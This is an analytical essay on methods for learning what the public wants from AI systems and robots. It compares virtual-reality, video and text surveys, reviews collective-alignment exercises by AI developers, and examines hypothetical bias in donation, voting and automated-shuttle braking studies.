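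Plomin and colleagues found no significant differences in trust or engagement among the three groups, and concluded that both headsets and screens are suitable for studying robots of this kind. The experiment was too small to support much confidence in this conclusion. They calculated that the comparison of trust ratings had only a 15.5% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one they observed.

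Larger experiments have also found that people judge physical and virtual robots similarly, but they didn't test how much room a robot should leave. Mara, Stein and colleagues (2021), in *User Responses to a Humanoid Robot Observed in Real Life, Virtual Reality*, showed 119 people a conversation between an actor and a child-sized robot. Some watched it live, and others saw a recording in a headset, on a 3D screen or on an ordinary one. The scene felt almost as immediate in the headset as it did live, with average ratings of 4.5 and 4.9 out of 7, compared with 3.4 on the ordinary screen. But the format had no significant effect on how eerie or likeable people found the robot, or on whether they said they would buy one. As with Chung's rainforest, a headset made people feel closer to the scene without detectably changing their evaluation of it. The robot also stayed on a stool throughout, so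 people had no reason to worry that it would run into them.

In *Influence of Simulation and Interactivity on Human Perceptions of a Robot*, Tsoi, Sterneck and colleagues (2024) had a robot lead people around a laboratory, either in person or in a browser simulation, and had others watch recordings of these encounters. The 160 participants rated the real robot as slightly more competent while following it, at 4.85 out of 7 compared with 4.55 for the simulated one. Their discomfort didn't differ significantly between the real and simulated robots, or between taking part and watching. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who collects preferences from video. However, the researchers recruited the in-person group through flyers and word of mouth and everyone else online, so differences between the two groups could have hidden or created differences between the formats.

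Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, combined 34 studies that compared physical robots with virtual or filmed ones. On average, the two did not differ significantly in how humanlike, socially present or engaging people found them. But results varied between studies, which suggests that a physical robot matters for some tasks and not for others. Hindi (2026) reports in *Do robots need bodies?* that members of the same team have since argued that a physical robot may be essential for studying movement through space, safety or physical risk. For a robot's speech or social signals, they think a virtual version may be enough. A robot choosing how close to pass someone is clearly among the cases that may need a physical robot, and so is the shuttle.

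A small indoor robot makes a real test possible. Participants could make a binding choice between two paths, then stand in a room while a physical Turtlebot drove the chosen path past them. At half a metre per second, the robot would put nobody in much danger. If another group made the same choices hypothetically in a headset, the difference between the two groups' choices would measure hypothetical bias in a judgement about how a machine should behave.

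## Surveys of what the public wants from AI systems

Most public surveys about AI behaviour concern chatbots. The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic have each asked about a thousand people how a chatbot should behave, and Anthropic has trained a model on the results. Virtual reality would add little to a survey about text chatbots, which have no physical presence. But the weaknesses in people's answers would also affect surveys about robots or shuttles, and some of these weaknesses have remedies that cost much less than virtual reality.

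### How public answers reach a model

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, invited about 1,000 American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the organisers sought a sample that roughly matched the country in age, gender, income and geography. Participants used Polis, an online platform for large group discussions, to vote on proposed rules or add their own. They therefore judged general principles rather than examples of how a chatbot would behave under them.

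The partners then trained a new model to follow the public's principles, according to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*. The name comes from constitutional AI, a training method in which an AI system compares possible replies using a short written list of principles, so people don't have to make every comparison. If a vote changes the list, it also changes the comparisons the model learns from. CIP called the project a pilot, and it covered one experimental model.

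OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and *Collective alignment* (2025) reports the results of an exercise of similar size. Participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. Each participant ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 invented prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices, without ever reading the Model Spec.

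OpenAI also had an AI model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement rate may overstate public support for the Model Spec because, as OpenAI points out, the ranking model had previously learned from data about human preferences. Its rankings may have matched people's partly because of that earlier training, regardless of what the Model Spec says. Having the same model rank the replies without the document would show how much of the agreement the document explains.

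The researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI's staff reviewed. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. It didn't ask the participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant. Some caution about adopting the proposals was justified, because someone who ranks four replies to a single political question has no reason to consider whether a permissive rule would help a propagandist send a million messages. Still, the participants had only an advisory role. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* listed this work, which the company calls collective alignment, among the forms of public feedback it was still investing in.

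### General questions, vague answers

Academic researchers have asked broader questions, though they had no model to change in response to the answers. In March 2024, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans how important four features were to them when choosing an AI service (*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, 2025). The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

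| Feature | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable information | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Measures against illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Efforts to reduce bias | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Encouraging positive social values | 4.55 | 4.43 |

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch attribute the higher American ratings to Americans' greater experience with AI. The difference could also arise because the two samples came from different survey companies, whose panels may attract different kinds of people. A general American habit of picking higher numbers is a less likely explanation, because it should have raised all four ratings by similar amounts, but the gaps range from 0.12 to 0.88.

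The bigger problem for a developer is that respondents could ask for everything, without giving up any accuracy to get more safety. So the ratings don't show whether people want a chatbot to answer a question about drug doses when the accurate answer could be dangerous. A shuttle survey with the same design would show that people consider both comfort and pedestrian safety very important, but the developer still wouldn't know how hard the shuttle should brake. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch recommend studying how people respond to concrete changes in AI systems instead of relying on abstract descriptions.

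An open question avoids suggesting answers to respondents. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 answers from PRISM, a public dataset about what people want from chatbots. PRISM's creators had asked the respondents, who were English-speaking online workers, to imagine instructing an AI language model and to describe, in two to five sentences, how it should always behave.

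Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But people meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted all sides of an argument, and some wanted facts that others find offensive. A chatbot that defers to experts on a disputed question will satisfy the first group but annoy the third.

Respondents disagreed on other matters. Of the 229 people who mentioned whether a chatbot should seem human, 131 were in favour, 76 were against, and the rest had mixed feelings. Many attached conditions, for example that a chatbot should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". A reward model trained on pairs of replies could easily learn the majority's preference without capturing the minority's preference or the conditions people attached.

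These answers show what comes to mind first, not everything people care about. The median respondent took 13 minutes to finish the survey of about 20 questions, and the average answer to this question was 40 words long. People may also leave out whatever chatbots already do well. The percentages depend partly on who sorted the answers. Two people who independently classified a tenth of the answers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

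This kind of vagueness is a form of missing detail, which a developer can easily supply. To learn what someone means by "truthful", the developer can show them one reply that reports the expert consensus and another that presents several views, and ask which they prefer and when. A few paragraphs of text are enough for this, whereas people needed a picture to understand the hectares on the Norfolk coast.

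### What people say and which reply they pick

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also compared what people say they want with how they use chatbots. They randomly sampled 50 conversations between PRISM participants and chatbots, and spent up to half an hour checking each factual claim. Only 12 of the conversations contained factual claims, and 9 of those included at least one mistake. In two cases, the user picked the reply with the most mistakes. The chatbots date from when the dataset was built, so the error rate is weak evidence about current ones.

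Two cases can't establish a gap between what people say and what they choose. Those users may not have been among the 49% who asked for truthfulness. If they were, they probably didn't notice the mistakes, since most were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented books by real authors. By contrast, one user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the chatbot until it made something up. People who want accurate answers but can't recognise them need a fact-checker, which virtual reality and real stakes can't replace. Their choices could still do harm in training, because a reward model would learn to favour the less accurate reply.

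Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, ran a larger test with data from OpenAI's exercise. In that exercise, participants ranked the replies to a prompt, then rated six criteria for a good reply from −10 to 10 and could add their own. For example, when the prompt asked whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, participants wanted evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides. The researchers combined these ratings into a score for any reply. They then asked 982 people, about 300 of them new to the project, to rank three replies to each of up to 20 prompts. When two replies had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

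The scores could predict individual choices poorly even if people usually want what they say they want. Each score pools the criteria of many people, so no single score can correctly predict the choices of two people who disagree. The replies were also similar, because the researchers had written two of them by revising the third, which people had liked best in the original exercise. The scores were better at predicting the group's average ranking, matching it on about 75% of pairs. They also predicted individual choices better when the gap between two scores was larger, as expected under the logit rule.

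Both the criteria and the rankings were hypothetical, since nobody had to use the chatbot they favoured. The experiment therefore tests whether two kinds of stated preference agree, but provides no evidence about hypothetical bias.

### Hypothetical risks

Hypothetical bias is a more obvious problem for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf with little supervision. An agent that books flights or invests savings has to know how much risk its user will accept. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, give the example of two itineraries. One has a long layover and takes 14 hours with 40% probability and 16 hours otherwise. The other has a short layover and takes 8 hours with 40% probability and 20 hours otherwise, because the traveller may miss the connection. Both take 15.2 hours on average, so someone who cares only about time and prefers the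 long layover is averse to risk.

Clatterbuck and colleagues advise developers not to rely on hypothetical choices like this one. Their main evidence is a 2002 experiment in which Holt and Laury gave people a list of ten choices between a cautious and a risky lottery. The cautious lottery paid $2.00 or $1.60, and the risky one paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payment rose by ten percentage points from one choice to the next. At 40%, the cautious lottery paid 16 cents more on average, and at 50%, the risky one paid 18 cents more. Someone indifferent to risk would switch to the risky lottery at 50%, and a cautious person would switch later.

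People switched later when they played for real money. Raising the stakes also made them more cautious when the money was real, but hardly affected their hypothetical choices. An agent that learned from hypothetical answers would therefore take more risks than its user would, especially with large sums. The direction of the bias seems fairly predictable here, unlike for the shuttle.

Clatterbuck and colleagues go further and say that hypothetical choices don't predict actual ones. Holt and Laury's comparison doesn't show that, because a survey that gets the average wrong can still identify the more cautious people. A better reason for doubt is that different survey methods rank the same people differently. If someone seems more cautious than a neighbour in one task but bolder in another, at least one of those rankings must be a poor guide to what the two would do with their savings.

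Clatterbuck and colleagues presume that developers won't make any choices binding when they adjust an agent to a new user, which would make the answers even less valid than those from laboratory experiments. But an agent is well placed to make choices binding. For example, an AI travel agent could ask about three trips the user is actually planning and warn that it will book one of them according to the answer.

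### Asking the same person again

Developers usually ask each person a question once. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which people answered the same moral questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, they saw 60 pairs of imaginary patients and decided which patient in each pair should receive the only available kidney. A few pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the details shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise.

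When one patient had a much stronger claim, people gave the same answer about 99% of the time. In controversial cases, they went against their own more common choice in around 10–18% of answers. In one such case, they chose between a patient who would gain 10 years of life, supported an elderly relative and had waited five years, and a patient who would gain 20 years, supported nobody and had waited three.

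These percentages understate how often two answers conflict. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time, which is typical for the controversial cases, will contradict themselves in 24% of pairs of answers. Allowing for the large differences in consistency between people lowers the average to about 20%. In the robot experiment, 31% of people's choices changed between the headset and a screen. If judging the robot's paths was about as hard as judging these patients, ordinary inconsistency would explain roughly two-thirds of those changes. This is only a rough guide, because the tasks are very different.

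Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. In the three controversial cases, people took a median of 8 seconds over answers that departed from their usual choice and 6 seconds over answers that matched it. They were also less consistent when the weights they generally gave to the patients' characteristics made the two patients almost equally deserving. The logit rule predicts this pattern, so answers are noisiest in the cases where a developer most needs guidance.

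Boerstler and colleagues were surprised that people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with each other. Statistical models fitted to two different sessions by the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, while models of different people agreed on about 74%. This comparison understates how much people agreed with themselves, because the models of one person used a single session each and were therefore less precise than the models of different people, which used all their sessions. Even for simulated people who followed a fixed rule perfectly, single-session models agreed only about 88% of the time.

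The samples were small, too. The larger experiment started with 82 people, of whom 52 answered at least half of the questions and were included in the analysis. People who keep coming back to a survey may well be more careful than those who drop out, so the general public could be less consistent. The participants also had no immediate stake in the decisions, and doctors or kidney patients might be more or less consistent.

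Interviews suggest that some changes of mind are improvements. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about similar kidney cases, including two from the earlier experiments. Four changed their minds about whether a factor mattered while explaining their opinion of it. One had said that the hours a patient could work after the operation shouldn't count, but then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Averaging away such changes as noise would be a mistake, because the later opinion has a reason behind it. But when asked for reasons, people may describe a tidier rule than the one they used.

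The interviews also showed that half of the participants used cut-offs or otherwise transformed the numbers, rather than simply adding up points. For example, some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Shuttle passengers may likewise accept a good deal of jolting to raise the margin from half a metre to one metre, but none to raise it from three metres to four. A single figure for how much braking a metre is worth would then be too low for small margins and too high for large ones, however carefully people had answered.

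Six of the 20 people were unsure of their judgements, and some wanted more information about the patients. Virtual reality could provide some of this information, but it can't resolve a judgement when the options are closely balanced.

### Which AI behaviours suit a virtual scene

A person who ranks two chatbot replies on a screen sees exactly what a user would see. Putting the same text on a virtual monitor would add no information and might make it harder to read, as happened with the small print on Peukert's virtual packages. Domurat's reasons for using a headset don't apply, because the choice of wording rarely depends on distance or the position of the reader's body.

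Survey respondents are not in the user's situation. In one prompt that OpenAI invented, a manager wanted to avoid hiring women without getting sued. The people who judged the replies were neither that manager nor a woman applying for the job. A headset could show them an office, but their own careers would not be at stake. It would be more useful to ask people about replies to questions they had asked for their own purposes, or to include people who have been in the applicant's position. If the chatbot talks, the developer should play respondents the voice instead of showing them the text, which they can do with headphones alone.

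A written description of a vehicle or robot leaves out much of what people will experience. Researchers can ask survey respondents whether a care robot should move quickly or slowly when it helps a patient out of bed, but few respondents know how it feels to lie still while a large machine leans over them. A virtual reality headset can show the robot at full size from the patient's position, but researchers would need a physical device to reproduce the grip and the lift, which may matter more to the patient than the view.

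A short scene also shows only the beginning of a long relationship. Visitors seemed to get used to Plomin and colleagues' virtual guide, and a patient may similarly find the care robot alarming at first and irritatingly slow a few days later. A developer who asked patients only after the first virtual lift would build a robot that suited their first reactions but not their later preferences.

Duration is an even bigger problem for an AI agent that works for weeks. Requiring it to always ask permission before spending money sounds sensible in a survey, but after the fortieth request in a week, the same person may prefer a spending limit. It is hard to imagine how small interruptions accumulate, and a ten-minute scene can't show this, but a trial with a small budget would. A virtual scene could show what it is like to be stranded at an airport after a missed connection, but it might make people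 too cautious by making the bad outcome vivid without clarifying how likely it is.

Sometimes a developer should not show respondents the scene. Almost all of Keswani and colleagues' participants volunteered that race, gender, religion and sexual orientation should play no part in who gets a kidney. A table of medical facts hides these traits, but a virtual ward would reveal at least some of them, along with how attractive or frightened each patient looked, and respondents might react to features they themselves consider irrelevant. The same applies to the pedestrian in front of the shuttle. The braking rule should be the same for everyone, so researchers should vary the pedestrian's appearance at random or show a plain figure.

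### Surveys with real consequences

Written questions about a chatbot already supply most of the detail and mainly lack consequences, which a developer can add without special equipment. A survey is consequential in the economists' sense if the company will use the answers to change its model and respondents believe this. Anthropic made its survey consequential with a single sentence inviting people to help pick the rules for a chatbot. A headset session would be more vivid than such a survey, but less consequential if nobody used the results.

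One respondent among a thousand has little influence, but far more than one voter in a national election. Respondents also need a stake in the outcome, as the shuttle's regular passengers have. For a chatbot, developers should survey regular users and people the chatbot could harm when others use it.

Giving respondents real influence over an AI system can create a new bias if the developer averages their ratings. Suppose a respondent wants a chatbot to be slightly warmer and would honestly rate warmth at 3 on a scale from −10 to 10. If they expect others to give negative ratings, they can pull the average towards what they want by answering 10. In a majority vote between two versions of the chatbot, they gain nothing by voting for the one they like less. A vote doesn't show how strongly people feel, but it removes this reason to exaggerate.

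A consequential survey still isn't a binding choice, because the developer may not follow the answers. OpenAI rejected some of the changes its participants' rankings had suggested, so it could honestly have promised only that the answers might change its models. A chatbot company could make a stronger promise by letting subscribers choose between two styles of reply and then giving each person the chosen style for the next month. The risk would usually be small, and the company could compare these choices with what a similar group says in an ordinary survey.

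As with automated vehicles, what people choose for themselves may differ from the rule they want for everyone. A judgement about a public rule is binding only if the developer lets a group decide and applies the result to the whole group, as when a town votes on its shuttles.

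## Donation and voting studies: immersion as persuasion

Whoever builds the virtual scene that residents watch before a town votes on its shuttles could sway the result. Charities use headsets to persuade people to donate. Kristofferson, Daniels and Morales report in *Using virtual reality to increase charitable donations* (2022) that one charity, Charity: Water, spent over $100,000 filming an appeal in Ethiopia. A developer needs a scene that helps people work out what they prefer without pushing them towards an answer. Experiments on donations and votes give some idea of how hard that is, because they measure what people do after receiving much the same content in different formats.

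### Do people give more after wearing a headset?

Kristofferson and colleagues showed undergraduates three real charity films, about a girl in India who needed surgery for a cleft lip, an autistic boy overwhelmed by the noise of a shopping mall, and a baby rhino drinking from a bottle. Some students wore a headset, while others watched the same 360-degree film on a large screen and used a mouse to look around. Everyone then had $5 to keep or give away.

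Headset users gave more on average to all three causes: $2.19 against $1.72 for the cleft lip charity, $3.49 against $2.93 for the autism charity, and $1.53 against $0.95 for the rhinos. Kristofferson and colleagues report all three differences as significant, but their test assumes that the variance of the donations equals the mean. The variance exceeded the mean in every group, and was more than twice the mean for the cleft lip film. In a plain comparison of the averages, the first two differences are about 1.5 standard errors and the third is about 2. The paper also reports a 62% increase for the cleft lip charity, but its averages imply 27%.

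People who gave anything gave nearly the same amount in both formats, so the headset mainly affected how many people gave.

Gugenishvili and Nyström (2024), in *Virtual Reality and Charitable Giving*, found that watching a documentary in a headset rather than on a desktop monitor had no significant effect on donations. They showed 100 people at a Finnish university a film about children displaced by war in one of the two formats. Five participants would each win a €50 voucher, and everyone decided in advance how much of it they would donate. Headset users felt more present (5.18 out of 7, compared with 3.94) and slightly more empathetic (5.78, compared with 5.32).

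Gugenishvili and Nyström suggest that their result differs from the earlier one because Finns expect the state to provide welfare, or because €50 is harder to give up than $5. But the shares of people who gave something suggest that the two results differ little.

| Film | People | Gave after screen | Gave after headset | Difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleft lip surgery | 202 | 44% | 56% | 12 points (7) |
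| Autism | 167 | 68% | 79% | 12 points (7) |
| Rhino | 123 | 37% | 64% | 27 points (9) |
| Displaced children | 100 | 67% | 79% | 12 points (9) |

The Finnish increase is almost identical to two of the three North American ones. Pooling all four gives an increase of about 15 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4.

The International Committee of the Red Cross funded a similar experiment in Geneva, published in 2023. The 267 participants, mostly students, first earned about 10 Swiss francs each by turning letters into numbers. They then spent five or six minutes in a simulated war zone, using a headset or a screen, trying to get a wounded child to an aid station. Headset users gave about 70 centimes more, roughly a fifth, but the difference was just short of statistical significance. Fourteen headset users gave more than they had earned, compared with five screen users, and these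 donors account for most of the difference. Whether the child survived had no detectable effect on donations.

Larger experiments outside the laboratory show less benefit from headsets. *Virtual reality is only mildly effective in improving forest conservation behaviors* (2024) describes one with 617 passers-by in a Brazilian shopping mall. Some watched a film about the Amazon in a headset and some on an ordinary screen, while a control group answered the questions before watching anything. Both formats made people more willing to contribute to a campaign for the Amazon and to share their contact details, but the headset had no detectable advantage over the screen. Three months later, however, headset viewers were more likely to engage with conservation content online.

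Nelson, Anggraini and Schlüter (2020), in *Virtual reality as a tool for environmental conservation and fundraising*, separated the effect of immersion from the effect of the film itself. Everyone who watched their five-minute film about coral reefs in Indonesia wore a headset, but half saw it all around them and half saw it on a flat rectangle straight ahead. A control group saw no film.

On Gili Trawangan, an island popular with divers, the researchers asked 271 people, mostly foreign tourists, to donate their own money. More people gave after the immersive film than after the flat one. When the narration was hopeful, viewers of the immersive film gave an average of 26,800 rupiah, about $2, compared with 14,600 after the flat film.

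In Bogor, Indonesia, 735 students and park visitors decided how much of a possible 100,000-rupiah lottery prize to donate. Compared with no film, the flat film raised donations by about 23,000 rupiah and the immersive film by about 28,000, but the difference between the two films was not significant. As in Brazil, most of the effect therefore came from watching a film at all.

Other results are mixed. *The Limited Benefits of Using Virtual Reality 360-Videos to Promote Empathy* (Martingano, 2021), a preregistered trial, found that a 360-degree film temporarily increased empathy for child refugees but did not increase real donations. *Observing the earth from space* found that a virtual view of the planet had no overall effect on donations, although people gave more when the view came with a voice-over than with music or silence. By contrast, *Current Issue Summary*, from the advertising research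 organisation ARF, describes an experiment in which virtual reality raised both the likelihood and the size of donations compared with traditional advertising.

Virtual reality can also change behaviour other than donating. The review *Digital technologies for behavioral change in sustainability domains* describes an experiment in which people cut down a virtual tree with a joystick that pushed back against their hands. Immediately afterwards, they used 20% fewer napkins than people who had read a description of the same task. In a second experiment, which also included a video group, the virtual tree had the strongest effect on behaviour a week later.

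A headset therefore seems to make some people more generous than a screen does, though the effect is modest and doesn't always appear. Some may give more because they now understand what life with a cleft lip is like, which wouldn't be a distortion. But Kristofferson and colleagues also suggest that people may be repaying the charity for an interesting experience. A resident who enjoyed a virtual shuttle ride might likewise reward the developer by approving of the way the shuttle brakes, whatever it is.

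### A virtual ride before a vote

People who give more to a charity after watching a film in its favour may have learned something or been persuaded. An experiment that also presents the case against can help distinguish the two. *Virtual Reality as a Tool for Political Decision-Making?* (2022) describes one by researchers in Zurich, who invented a Swiss ballot proposal for large state subsidies for a Hyperloop, an ultrafast train that runs in a near-vacuum tube. The 179 participants, almost all students, read a short summary and divided 100 points between yes and no. They then received arguments either for or against the proposal, in a longer text or during a virtual ride from Zurich to Geneva, and voted again. The table shows the average number of points for yes, with the figure of 53 inferred from the published averages.

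| Format | First vote | After arguments for | After arguments against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 51 | 53 | 37 |
| Headset | 52 | 65 | 58 |

Arguments against the Hyperloop turned readers against it, but headset users who received the same arguments became slightly more in favour of it. The 21-point difference between the two groups is much too large to be due to chance.

How the researchers staged the arguments probably explains much of this. In the ride meant to discourage people, they placed a campaign poster at the station entrance, a sickness bag in the seat pocket, and a newspaper with a headline about higher taxes. But the participant still bought a ticket, buckled up and arrived safely in Geneva, and that experience was an argument in favour, far more noticeable than a detail like the sickness bag.

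Interviews with 32 of the participants make this more worrying. Those who had read the text noticed that it gave only one side. Very few headset users noticed any slant, although some remarked that virtual reality could manipulate people. One called it "a bit manipulative" and trusted the text more, but said virtual reality had influenced their whole decision.

The vote in the experiment was fictitious, so nobody knows whether a real one would shift as much. The experiment also had no group that watched on a screen, and an ordinary video of a pleasant ride might have worked just as well. The researchers conclude that the choice of arguments matters less in virtual reality, because it made a significant difference of 16 points among readers and a non-significant difference of 7 points among headset users. That conclusion is uncertain, because the published figures imply a standard error of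 about 6 points for the 9-point gap between those two effects.

### A benchmark that moves

If a headset makes people give more real money, the gap between hypothetical and real donations can shrink without the answers becoming any more accurate, as in the earlier yogurt example. Suppose a headset adds h to the average hypothetical donation and r to the average real one:

**Change in the gap = h − r**

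A headset narrows the gap between overstated pledges and real gifts whenever its effect on gifts (r) is larger than its effect on pledges (h). This is true even if h is positive, which means the headset has moved pledges further from what people give without one.

To avoid this problem, the benchmark has to come from people who never saw the virtual scene. Collecting the real choices outside the headset isn't always enough. The students in Kristofferson and colleagues' study had already taken off their headsets and gone back to their desks when they decided whether to give.

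The donations of the students who used a screen are not a neutral benchmark either, because those students had also just watched an appeal. In Bogor, people who saw no film gave much less than people who saw the flat version. Every real choice follows some presentation of the options, so a researcher who reports a smaller gap between hypothetical and real choices should also report what each group had seen and whether the real choices changed.

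The few available results don't show whether a headset changes h or r more. In two of Kristofferson and colleagues' experiments, the headset raised real donations but had no detectable effect on whether people said they would do things like visit the charity's website or sign up for its newsletter. In Geneva, headset users said much more readily that the experience would motivate people to become regular donors, but the increase in their own donations was uncertain. The first pattern would narrow the gap between h and r and the second would widen it, but none of these experiments measured hypothetical bias, because the questions weren't about the donation itself. Chung measured it and found that the headset had no clear effect on either pledges or real gifts to the Amazon.

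One way to tell information from persuasion is to ask whether the real experience would change people's minds in the same way. If residents want gentler braking after a virtual ride, and people change their minds similarly after their first real ride, the virtual ride has probably taught the residents something. If only the virtual ride has this effect, it has persuaded them. Researchers can't yet run this test for the Hyperloop from Zurich to Geneva, because no one can ride it.

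The coral reef results are weak evidence against the idea that a surrounding film works by supplying experience that people lack. If it did, it should matter most to those who have never seen a reef. But the surrounding film raised giving compared with the flat one on Gili Trawangan, where 83% of people had seen a reef, and made no detectable difference in Bogor, where only 51% had.

Nelson and colleagues suggest another explanation, that headsets were so new to people in Bogor that even the flat film gripped them. One participant who couldn't swim shrieked when putting on the headset. The two groups also donated different kinds of money, so comparing them can't settle the question.

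### Who chooses the viewpoint

The Zurich researchers had everyone experience the Hyperloop as a passenger, but several of their arguments against it concerned other people, such as residents of rural areas without a station, taxpayers, and anyone who cared about the landscape along the route. *Virtual Reality as a Tool for Political Decision-Making?* acknowledges that such things are hard to show during a ride, and that pictures can't express uncertainty without words or added graphics. Because a virtual train either runs or crashes, viewers can't see the difference between a technology that is ready and one that might not be.

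The researchers also left out accidents, power cuts and loss of cabin pressure to avoid frightening people. That was responsible, but it meant people saw the benefits without the dangers.

A shuttle developer can choose from at least three viewpoints. A passenger standing in the aisle sees the other passengers lurch forward and the pedestrian as a small figure beyond the windscreen. The pedestrian sees a heavy vehicle approaching but can't see the person inside with the cup of coffee. An operator supervising the fleet from a control room sees delays, complaints and the record of thousands of stops, but doesn't feel the jolt or the fright.

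Organisations can have reasons to choose different viewpoints, such as the aisle for a company worried about losing passengers and the kerb for a group campaigning for safer streets. None of the donation and voting experiments showed the same event from different positions, so we can't use them to estimate how much the viewpoint would change people's answers.

The designer also decides who appears in the scene. In *How good is “VR for Good”?*, a doctoral thesis on virtual reality for social causes, Nikolaou (2022) used software to remove the people from a 360-degree scene to test whether their presence is what moves viewers. A developer could just as easily remove an elderly passenger who is struggling to hold on.

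Viewers who can look around may still miss what the designer has included. Many people in Bogor stared straight ahead throughout the 360-degree film, as if it were flat.

Defenders of virtual reality can fairly reply that text also conveys a viewpoint. A survey that describes hard braking as "a brief jolt" is biased, and in Zurich the choice of written arguments moved the vote by 16 points. The ZHAW, the university of applied sciences that took part in the voting study, points out that people may misread official voting information and vote differently from how they intended. But readers can go back over a text, quote a slanted sentence and ask for the other side, and the interviews showed that this is much harder with a virtual ride.

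A better argument for vivid scenes is that people neglect what they can't see. In an article summarised by the University of Geneva (2020), Giuseppe Ugazio, a professor of behavioural philanthropy, argues that people feel they must help someone right in front of them but not always someone in a distant country. He thinks virtual reality could counter this bias by making distant people feel closer. Chung similarly suggests that people may overlook the size of a conservation programme partly because they have never experienced the place. If shuttle passengers barely think about the pedestrian, showing them the scene from the kerb could correct that omission.

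However, a scene draws attention only to what it contains. Someone who has felt one pedestrian's fright may forget the passengers who are jolted by hard stops all year. A more vivid scene also doesn't always increase concern. When Kristofferson and colleagues showed 114 people a graphic film about cruelty in the poultry industry, headset users were more physically aroused than screen users but gave less. The researchers think people withdrew to protect themselves. A near miss that is too frightening could similarly lead residents to choose any answer that ends the scene.

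The Zurich researchers modelled their text on the Swiss government's voting booklet, which normally sets out the arguments on both sides. A town could likewise let passengers and pedestrians each commission a virtual scene, and show residents both. It would still need to explain in writing what neither scene can show, such as how rarely a pedestrian steps out in front of the shuttle.

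## The design of a direct test

No published experiment appears to have asked people in several formats how an AI system should behave and then checked their answers against choices that had real consequences for them. A few come close. De Heuvel and colleagues trained robots on answers from three formats, but no participant met a real robot. *Preferences for automated taxis* (2024) compares choices made in a headset with choices made on a screen, but both were hypothetical. In *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios* (2024), 18 people tried to cross in front of an automated vehicle at a real crossing and in a virtual copy. They were more cautious in virtual reality, but the researchers studied how people crossed, not how they wanted the vehicle to drive. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared written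 instructions with choices between lotteries as ways to teach an AI agent about a person's attitude to risk, but they did not use virtual reality.

The closest design comes from transport research. Fayyaz, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Stated Choices and Simulated Experiences*, had 74 people in Sydney choose between a toll motorway that always took 6 minutes and a free urban road that took 4 to 12 minutes. Everyone made the same five choices in an online survey and in a driving simulator built from a real car. In the simulator, they had to drive the route they chose for its full duration, and an experimenter took any toll out of a jar of dollar coins that made up part of their reward. They chose the toll road 36% of the time in the survey and 26% of the time in the simulator.

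The order affected the gap, which was 12 percentage points among people who took the survey first and 6 points among those who started in the simulator. A direct test should therefore give the survey and the simulator to different people. People also took a practice drive on both roads before choosing in the simulator, so they had more experience there as well as more at stake. Researchers have to vary experience and stakes independently to separate their effects.

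### Choices that passengers ride out

For the shuttle, each participant would choose between pairs of stops. In one pair, the gentle stop might brake at 1.5 m/s², while the hard stop brakes at 3.5 m/s² and leaves an extra metre between the shuttle and the pedestrian. Some people would read a description of the stops, some would watch a video filmed from a passenger's seat, and some would experience the stops from the same seat in a VR headset. Within each format, a random half would answer hypothetically. The other half would know that one of their choices, drawn at random, will determine how a real shuttle brakes while they ride it on a closed course.

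Such rides are feasible. Carlowitz, Madigan and Goodridge (2026), in *Balancing comfort and efficiency*, report a study in which a real automated vehicle drove 41 people around a test track and braked at 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 m/s². Passengers generally preferred the two gentler rates, but they accepted the hardest one when a pedestrian came into view more unexpectedly. The pedestrian must therefore appear equally early in every format of the shuttle test. Otherwise, a difference in timing could look like an effect of the headset. Passengers in the study rated stops that the researchers had selected, so the main novelty of the shuttle test would be to let passengers decide.

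A test plan for braking comfort from NIST, the US standards institute, would help other tracks repeat the experiment. In *Experimental Setup for the Comfort Evaluation in Automated Vehicle*, Guo, Kedia and colleagues (2026) vary the starting speed and stopping distance, and record the deceleration, how abruptly it changes, and how long the braking lasts. Researchers could program the virtual stops from these recordings, so that people in the headset see the same stop they might later ride.

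*Human&vehicle-in-the-loop test method in human factors research on automated vehicles* (Steimle, Stange and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that combines a moving test vehicle with simulated traffic. A passenger would feel a real jolt when the shuttle braked for a virtual pedestrian, but the pedestrian would be in no real danger, so nobody would benefit from the wider margin.

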